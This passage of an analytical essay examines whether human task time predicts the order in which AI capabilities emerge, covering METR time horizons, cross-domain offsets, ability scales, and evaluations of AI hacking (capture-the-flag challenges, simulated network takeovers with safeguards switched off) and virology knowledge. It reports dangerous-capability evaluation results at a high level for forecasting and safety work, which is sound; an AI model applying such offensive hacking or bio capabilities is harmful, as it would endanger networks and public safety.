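The people METR tested may also have lacked a strong reason to work fast. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which a model's success rate and people's success rate cross. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the people METR tested. But if people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the success rates would cross at only 35.9 minutes. METR's ordinary time horizon doesn't depend on the human success rate in this way, but it depends on how quickly people worked.

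How familiar people are with a project matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from METR's own software to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A constant ratio between the two groups' times would leave the order of tasks unchanged, but a ratio that varies this much can reverse it. For example, a fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor six hours at 18 times as long, while a fix that takes a maintainer an hour would take a contractor five hours at 5 times as long.

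For dangerous tasks, a forecaster should use the times of competent people who are new to the target or laboratory. Times from specialists who already know it would make tasks that depend on local knowledge look easier for AI than they are.

Timing people is slow and expensive, but Fulcrum's essay reported that price was a poor substitute in SWE-Lancer, whose roughly 1,400 jobs paid more than a million dollars in total. A client may pay well for a simple repair because it is urgent, and a freelancer may accept little for a hard job that looked easy in the advertisement.

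Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate, from task descriptions, how long each task would take a person. On Cybench, the estimates were consistently too long, but the order of the challenges was roughly right. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates for long and short tasks were too similar. Overestimating every time by the same factor doesn't change the predicted order, but estimates that bunch together are of little use for predicting it.

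### The trend up to November 2026

The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from early 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days.

Other tasks give similar growth rates. Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months using difficulties estimated from AI results. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found about five months on a different benchmark, using human times estimated by a language model. But on SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days. They suggest that the annotators who estimated task times had in mind people who already knew the software, and so may have underestimated how long the easier tasks would take a contractor. Such underestimates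 would make early models look weaker than they were and later progress look faster.

By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models and could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next results, from a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

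In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at one 40-hour work week in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

The trend would look much the same if human time put many tasks in the wrong order of difficulty for AI, so only results for individual tasks can show whether human time predicts that order. A better model solves more tasks, so its horizon goes up whether or not it solves them in order of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score, which depends mainly on how many tasks it solves. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. Errors in human times had little effect on ErnestScribbler's doubling times, which supports this explanation.

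### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November suite also includes tasks whose answers software can't easily check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

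These results count against ranking tasks by how long they take people. Scoring a philosophical argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so a ranking by human time would predict that models master it before week-long software projects. Yet models that complete such projects still score arguments worse than people do. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, as it can for most programming and mathematics. However, two kinds of task are a small sample, and having a lower average score than people is a different standard from failing half of all attempts.

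Agents' measured performance depends on how evaluators score the work, even in programming. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still need more work before anyone could use it. A model can therefore succeed at a task by one standard and fail by another, although the task has only one recorded human time.

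Results from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam's METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes.

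The comparison is rough because Naam used horizons converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than horizons METR had measured. Some requests in the companies' data may also have been impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses.

Even a 33-fold gap would not by itself change the order of tasks, because human time could still rank real work correctly if all of it were harder for AI by the same factor. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's trend is more worrying for forecasters. Kwa and colleagues had found similar rates of progress on tidier and messier tasks, but software could score even their messiest ones. If Naam is right, the lag between tidy tasks and real work is growing, and a correction for messiness that fits today's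 models will be too small for later ones.

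## Comparisons between domains, with one difficulty scale or several

To predict the order in which dangerous capabilities emerge, a forecaster has to compare tasks from different domains, so they need to know the offsets between those domains. METR has measured one offset equivalent to a 40- to 100-fold difference in human time.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time horizon method to nine existing benchmarks with public scores and at least rough estimates of how long their tasks take people. On science questions, contest maths and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months, similar to the results on METR's own software tasks. On computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100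 times shorter than on software.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of tasks on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, with a median time of about 112 seconds, when the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined, often after the agent had made a detailed and correct plan. But inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the poor performance, because time horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying text.

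The 40- to 100-fold figure is rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not measure how steeply success falls with task length there. It used the slope from its software tasks instead. This assumption matters little when a model scores near 50%, because its horizon is then close to the typical task length. METR divides OSWorld's human times by the human success rate, which raises 112 seconds to about 155. If every task took that long and a model solved 40% of them, METR's slope would give a horizon of 97 seconds, about 62 times shorter than 100 minutes. With half the slope, the horizon would be 99 times shorter than 100 minutes, and with twice the slope, 49 times shorter.

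The human times are a bigger problem. For one set of maths problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For competitive programming, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR assumes that contestants in the AIME, an American maths contest, spend about 24 minutes on the hardest question and that a strong contestant has only a 10% chance of solving it, so it counts the question as a task of about four hours. It made no such adjustment for its software tasks. Errors of this kind can't account for a gap of 40 to 100 times, but they could easily change whether maths or software has the longer horizon.

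Physical tasks may have an offset as large as that of computer use. METR (2026), which shares a main author with the original time horizon study, repeated the comparison and added that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Domains that look alike can also have very different offsets. Computers beat the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. A forecaster who measured the offset on chess and applied it to all "games of strategy" would have predicted the Go and poker wins far too early. Forecasts for "hacking" or "biology" could go wrong in the same way, since both are much broader categories than games of strategy.

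### From an offset to a delay

A simple model separates what human time can predict from what it can't:

AI difficulty = constant + slope × log₂(human time) + domain offset + residual

The slope is how much harder a task becomes for AI each time its human time doubles. The domain offset is the same for every task in a domain, and the residual is whatever makes an individual task unusually hard or easy. Dividing the offset by the slope converts the offset into doublings of human time. Three doublings, for example, are an eightfold gap in human time.

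If time horizons grow at the same rate in both domains, an offset also corresponds to a fixed delay, which is the number of doublings multiplied by the time that each one takes:

| Horizon shorter by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 | 37 months | 19 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |

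METR's long-run doubling time for software is seven months, and the estimate from late 2026 is 3.6 months. METR put computer use about two years behind software, which fits the four-month doubling time it saw in 2024. Faster AI progress shortens the delay between capabilities emerging in different domains, even if the offset between those domains stays the same.

METR found different growth rates in different domains. Time horizons doubled about every three months on AIME practice questions but only every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If two domains start with equal horizons and one doubles every four months and the other every 20, the first horizon will be about 28 times as long as the second after two years. Computer use improved about as fast as software tasks, but METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

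An offset this large can reverse the order that human time predicts. If the offset is 64-fold, or six doublings, a one-hour computer-use task is as hard for AI as a 64-hour software task. AI would then probably master an eight-hour software task before the one-hour computer-use task, although human time alone suggests the opposite. If residuals follow a normal distribution with a typical size of a factor of four, roughly what Liu and colleagues found for METR's tasks, the prediction from human time has only a 14% chance of being right, compared with 86% for a prediction corrected for the offset.

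For many dangerous capabilities, nobody knows the offset. If offsets are typically a factor of eight in either direction, and one task takes people eight times as long as another, a forecaster will get their order right about 72% of the time when the tasks come from different, unfamiliar domains. If both tasks came from the same domain, the forecaster would be right 86% of the time.

Testing current models on a domain's easier tasks may reveal its offset early, but only if AI difficulty rises with human time at the same rate in each domain. METR's data suggest that it doesn't. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, models' success fell much more steeply with human time than on METR's software tasks. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, but METR estimated that they take five times as long. Hard problems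 in programming contests probably need a clever idea as well as more work. In a domain like that, an offset measured on easy tasks would make AI seem closer to solving the hard ones than it is.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about videos fell only slowly with video length, from 82% for videos under two minutes to 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 16 hours. But video length is a poor measure of how hard a question is for people, since a person can skip to the relevant part.

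### The case for a single scale

If one underlying ability explained most differences between AI models, researchers could order tasks from every domain on a single scale of AI difficulty. Researchers often look for such an ability with factor analysis, in which they take many models' scores on many tests and look for a small number of underlying abilities that would make the scores rise and fall together.

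Factor analyses of language models have found different numbers of abilities. The ADeLe Team, which has a rival method, summarises three of these analyses. Ilić (2023) found one general factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Burnham (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, found two. One was close to general ability, and the other was a profile typical of Claude models, with strong programming but weak vision and maths.

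The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further than factor analysis by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks as well as the ability of the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses the two-parameter IRT formula but replaces a model's chance of answering a single question correctly with its average score on a whole benchmark. A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had a score on every benchmark, but enough models had scores on several of the same ones to link them all.

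The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If that continues, models should reach 50% on one benchmark about a year later than on another that is 0.55 units easier. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities need this kind of prediction, and it requires no human data. But Ho and colleagues expect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet do well on them, so the scale is least reliable for capabilities that models don't yet have.

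The capability scores also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The two measures therefore rank models similarly, but this result is not evidence about the order of tasks.

Some of this agreement would exist even if AI had many separate abilities. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, the models Ho and colleagues studied range from much weaker early models to GPT-5, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Comparing models released at the same time would be a stricter test of whether skill in one domain goes with skill in another.

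A single scale misses some differences between companies' models. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The order in which dangerous capabilities emerge could therefore differ between companies. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities and say they chose one for simplicity.

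### Adding people to the scale

Ho and colleagues' scale contains only AI models, so it can't show whether people find the same benchmarks hard. A version from August 2026 adds nine groups of people as test-takers, including average adults, experts in a field and committees of experts.

A single difficulty scale can't fit both people and models, because it would have to rank benchmarks in the same order for both. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

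The 2026 version therefore gives every model and every group of people four abilities, on which each benchmark draws in different proportions. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. The best models compared with people very differently on three of the abilities:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average adults, below experts |
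| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Long tasks done by agents | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |

The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the newest models.

Average adults find the puzzles far easier than the science questions, yet models overtook experts on the science questions first. This is partly because science benchmarks reward breadth of knowledge. A model has read about all of chemistry, including the parts outside a chemist's specialty. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or hack computers, experts answered 43% of the questions correctly and the best model answered 81%.

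The evidence that AI has several abilities is stronger than the evidence for where people stand on each one. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities without added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still behind average adults on abstract puzzles but about to overtake every group of people on long tasks.

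The four-ability version also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That suits an exam, where marks gained on some questions offset marks lost on others, but not a weapons project in which every step is necessary. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but their calculations did not converge on a solution.

### Hazardous knowledge and safe behaviour

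*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, looks for separate abilities in models' answers to individual questions. It applies a version of IRT that allows for several abilities to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six general reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the analysis had no information about which benchmarks were which.

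Two dimensions emerged, largely matching the two kinds of benchmark. The first, general reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The second, safety, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value with scores on six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it.

WMDP was one of the ten safety benchmarks, but its results differed from those of most of the others. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. The correlation with reasoning is negative because Ai2 counts an answer as good if the model refuses or doesn't know the hazardous information. Models that reasoned better tended to reveal more hazardous knowledge, and there was no clear relationship between how much they revealed and how well they resisted harmful requests in other tests.

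BenchMIRT supports a general factor that includes hazardous knowledge, because WMDP and the academic tests, which measure what models can do, all followed one dimension. The second dimension, safety, is little evidence against a single scale of difficulty, because it mostly reflects propensity. Nearly any model can refuse a request.

This support covers only a narrow range of tasks. All six reasoning benchmarks consist of written questions, so the analysis could not have revealed a separate ability for vision or for long tasks. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The correlation also shows only which models have more knowledge, not how much knowledge a model would need before it could help someone cause harm.

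The ADeLe Team has a more basic objection to all methods that infer abilities from differences between models. These methods miss any ability that every model has or that no model has yet, so the number of abilities they find changes as new models replace old ones. Psychologists have less of this problem because human populations change much more slowly.

### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) avoids this by defining the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) rates every item on 18 demands.

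| Kind of demand | Demands |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention and search; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming concepts and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; applied, formal, natural and social sciences |
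| Other (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how long it takes a competent person, on a logarithmic scale) |

Each demand has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), and each level has a written description and three example items. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the right answer. Human time, the basis of METR's method, is only one of the 18 demands.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every demand, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items and agreed on a level for each. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

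Zhou and colleagues next measure a model's ability on each demand. For natural science, for example, they keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The 18 abilities make up a model's ability profile.

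This estimate depends much less on the choice of test items than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the natural science items. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average score would have dropped below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3. The estimate also uses only that model's results, so it doesn't change when new models appear.

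Comparing a model's ability profile with an item's demands gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and an item requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4, and its high third ability doesn't make up for this. This comparison suits dangerous projects with several necessary steps better than a method that lets strengths make up for weaknesses.

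For their main test of prediction, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program on the demand ratings and the model's past results to estimate its chance of solving a new item. They judged the estimates by how often an item that the model solved had received a higher estimate than an item that it failed. Guessing would achieve 50%. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

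| Items to predict | From demand ratings | From the text, with a fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Items from unseen tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

The demand ratings had the greatest advantage on unseen benchmarks, the closest match to a new domain. But on those benchmarks they did worst for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard items.

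These results are about which items an existing model can solve, but a forecast of emergence has to predict what a future model will be able to do. A program trained on o1's results can't show which of o1's abilities the next model will improve most. The profiles do offer some clues, since knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding of other minds. The order in which capabilities emerge may therefore depend on whether developers put resources into larger models or into more reasoning.

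ADeLe's first version covers only written questions with answers that a language model can grade. It contains few items at level 5 or above and only around 300 that mainly test understanding of other minds. It would need many new items, and probably new demands, to cover an agent that breaks into a network over several days.

### Do the levels measure human difficulty?

ADeLe ties its levels to the share of people who would succeed, so that a level would mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues give a second definition: an item is at the highest level L for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people would include someone who solves it. Under that definition, about three people in 1,000 would solve a level 3 item, compared with one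 in 100 under the rule of thumb.

Nobody had set the levels by testing people on the items, and one of the paper's own examples doesn't fit the rule. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, which should mean about one person in 1,000 can answer it, but most five-year-olds can.

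In February 2026, Romero and colleagues tried to connect ADeLe's levels to human results. They collected questions with known success rates from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources, and rated the questions' demands using ADeLe's descriptions. Because the test-takers did not represent the world's population, the researchers asked language models to estimate what share of that population would answer each question correctly, taking into account age, schooling and forgetting.

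In a check of this method, language models estimated the success rates of everyone who took a test from the rates of one group, such as women or people from one country. On the ICAR reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the group's unadjusted rates. On the TIMSS school tests, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than that of the unadjusted rates. Estimating results for the whole world is a much bigger step, and there are no true rates to check those estimates against.

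Romero and colleagues then calculated how quickly the estimated success rate falls as the level rises. If the levels worked as intended, each step up would divide the share of people who succeed by 10 on every scale. The actual factor was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 7 for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Two extra levels would therefore reduce the share who succeed about a thousandfold for volume and 26-fold for knowledge, but make almost no difference for comprehension. On the scale for understanding other minds, people did slightly better at higher levels, probably because there were few items.

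These figures are uncertain because many of the questions were multiple-choice. On a question with four options, a quarter of people would be right by guessing, far more than the one in 100 expected at level 3. Guessing may therefore hide some of the difference between levels. Still, the results give little reason to treat level 4 on one scale as equal to level 4 on another.

ADeLe's levels are therefore more a substitute for human difficulty than a measure of it. They describe what a task requires in terms people understand, and on some scales they roughly follow how many people succeed. But they are useful for prediction because they can be compared with AI results, and they would be just as useful if they were unrelated to human performance.

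With this method, evaluators could rate the demands of a dangerous task, such as building a weapon, from a description, without timing or testing anyone. They would then need to know how well models perform at those levels of demand on harmless tasks, and whether the 18 demands include everything that makes the dangerous task hard. If the task also requires manual skill in a laboratory, for example, an ability profile based on written questions will not show when AI can do it.

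## Hacking, biology and autonomous replication

People and AI agents have attempted the same hacking challenges for several years, so researchers can check in some detail whether models become able to solve them in the order of their difficulty for humans. In biology, researchers have experts' scores on written questions and a few trials with novices. For autonomous replication, they have almost no results from human attempts.

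### First-solve times in hacking contests

Much of the human data on hacking comes from capture-the-flag contests. Teams look for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable software and prove they have broken in by submitting a hidden string of text called the flag. A challenge's first-solve time is how long the first team took to solve it.

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 40 professional-level challenges from four contests, with first-solve times from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven. Between them, the models solved 73% of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the longer ones.

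This boundary is very sharp, but the set-up may partly explain it. Each model could take only 15 actions per challenge, so it would have failed any challenge that needed more, however well it understood the problem. Most attempts below the boundary also failed. Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at these shorter challenges succeeded, but the scores they report add up to only 31 successes. A score of 73% is possible only if there were at least 11 such challenges, which means at least 88 attempts, so at most 35% succeeded.

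Models had more trouble finding a solution than carrying one out. When the researchers broke each challenge into smaller questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed a challenge with a first-solve time of just over two hours, although it had three attempts and a more flexible way to control its computer. The hardest challenge required several separate insights, and no model solved it even with a strong hint. These results fit Hilton's model, in which a task is as hard as its hardest part, better than a model in which the risk of failure builds up minute by minute.

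First-solve times are an odd measure of human difficulty because they record the fastest team, not a typical one. They also depend on how many teams took part. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) lists 4,493 teams for the largest contest and just over 500 for the smallest. If teams' times on a challenge were log-normally distributed with a typical spread of a factor of two, the fastest of 4,493 teams would be about a third quicker than the fastest of 500 equally skilled ones. Teams can also choose which challenges to try first, so a long first-solve time may only mean that no team started that challenge early.

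Difficulty labels can be a poor guide too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* reports models' average scores on individual challenges, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Models averaged 69% on one example labelled 0, the easiest level, but only 3% on another with the same label. They scored higher than 3% on examples labelled 2 (16%) and 3 (8%). These few examples can't show how common such reversals are, but Liu and colleagues also found only a loose relation between Cybench's first-solve times and AI results.

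### Cyber time horizons

Three groups have applied METR's time horizon method to hacking. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a first estimate from June 2025, based on five benchmarks and one attempt per task. Peters's firm, Lyptus Research, then repeated the work with ten professional security experts, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, timed experts on just over a third of its tasks for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and used expert estimates for the rest.

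| Source | Models | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models in June 2025 | 6 minutes, at 50% success | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | About 3 hours, at 50% success | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 minutes, at 80% success | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do. The horizon increases thirtyfold between the first two rows, from 6 minutes to three hours, but the models are less than a year apart. Doubling every 5.7 months would produce only about a threefold or fourfold increase in that time, so most of the increase must come from changes in the tasks, the set-up or the human times.

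The way people were timed is a likely cause. Peters relied heavily on first-solve times, while METR times individual professionals. This difference affects comparisons between domains. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a software horizon of 110 minutes, 18 times as long as the best hacking horizon that Peters measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, only four times as long as its hacking horizon in the Lyptus study. Much of the change in this ratio may come from a different way of timing people, rather than from hacking rapidly catching up with software.

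AISI's growth rates are better evidence about the offset between hacking and software. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for the hacking horizon is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results at the same 80% success rate. Leaving out any one model kept the hacking estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If the two horizons keep growing at similar rates, the offset between them will stay about the same, and progress in one domain will help predict progress in the other.

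However, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. By May 2026, AISI's tasks were also nearly too easy to measure them. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Whether a model can do a long hacking task therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on tokens.

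### Did the easier challenges fall first?

AISI also sorts hacking tasks by the expertise they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. Models have broadly mastered these levels in the expected order. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any of them before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later.

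The levels overlapped considerably, though. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, when models on average still failed half of their apprentice-level attempts. The human expertise a task required indicated which level models would master first, but models could still complete a particular expert-level task before mastering the easier ones. AISI publishes these results by level rather than by task, so outsiders can't calculate a rank correlation.

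FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, gives a less orderly result. The challenges use real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, and Irregular sorts them by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
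| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were right about the hardest group, but both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones. These are predictions rather than measured human times, so they may misjudge what people find difficult. Nobody can know beforehand how long a search for unknown flaws in real software will take, or whether there are any to find.

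When progress is fast, AI can also become able to solve easy and hard challenges at almost the same time. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people had eight hours and help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Even those with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

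The two RAND tests used different models, and the first measured people working with a chatbot while the second measured an agent working almost alone. Still, by the second test, models could solve both challenges that people found easy and challenges that defeated nearly all of them. If models mastered these challenges in order of human difficulty, they could have done so entirely within the eight months between the tests.

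### From single challenges to whole networks

A real attack requires many steps across several computers. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it, or a little under 40 minutes per step.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

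Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on the range, with up to 40 times as many tokens, is lower than human time would suggest. It succeeded every time at single tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. If the failure rate per hour of human time is constant, a model that succeeds at 95% of 12-hour tasks should succeed at about 92% of 20-hour ones. The 60% comes from only ten attempts, and AISI's 20 hours for the range is an estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attacks on whole networks have their own offset, even compared with other hacking tasks. A forecaster who used only capture-the-flag results would have expected AI to manage these attacks too early.

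The delay was short. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

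AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore shows that models can take over a fairly secure network when nobody responds, but it is much weaker evidence about networks whose defenders notice an attack and try to stop it. Such defenders also make human time harder to define, because their actions affect how long an attack takes.

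### Expert knowledge in virology

The best-known comparison between models and experts in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. Each question offers several statements, and a test-taker must identify all the correct ones to get any credit. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

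These are averages, so they show that o3 had overtaken experts on this type of question, but not whether models first learned to answer the questions that experts find easier. The test doesn't reliably rank its questions by human difficulty. That would require many virologists to answer each question, and few people are qualified to answer one written for a narrow specialty.

The test was meant to cover tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory rather than from textbooks. For example, an experienced virologist may know why an experiment failed even though the researcher followed the written instructions exactly. Very few people could answer such questions, so a difficulty scale based on the general population's error rate would rank them near the top. A forecaster using that scale would have expected models to learn this knowledge late. Instead, o3 outscored most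 of the virologists at about the time a model first completed one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks.

One explanation is that knowledge can be scarce without being complicated. A person has to spend years in a particular kind of laboratory to learn it, and few have a reason to. But laboratory workers describe their failures and remedies in theses, methods sections and online discussions. A model can learn from all of these even if there are few virologists, as long as enough of them have written something down.

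This explanation applies only to knowledge that someone can put into words. A written test can include questions about what probably went wrong with an experiment, but it can't measure whether someone has steady hands or would notice the problem at the bench. Tacit knowledge that nobody writes down should come later for models, and the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't measure it.

### Novices with AI help

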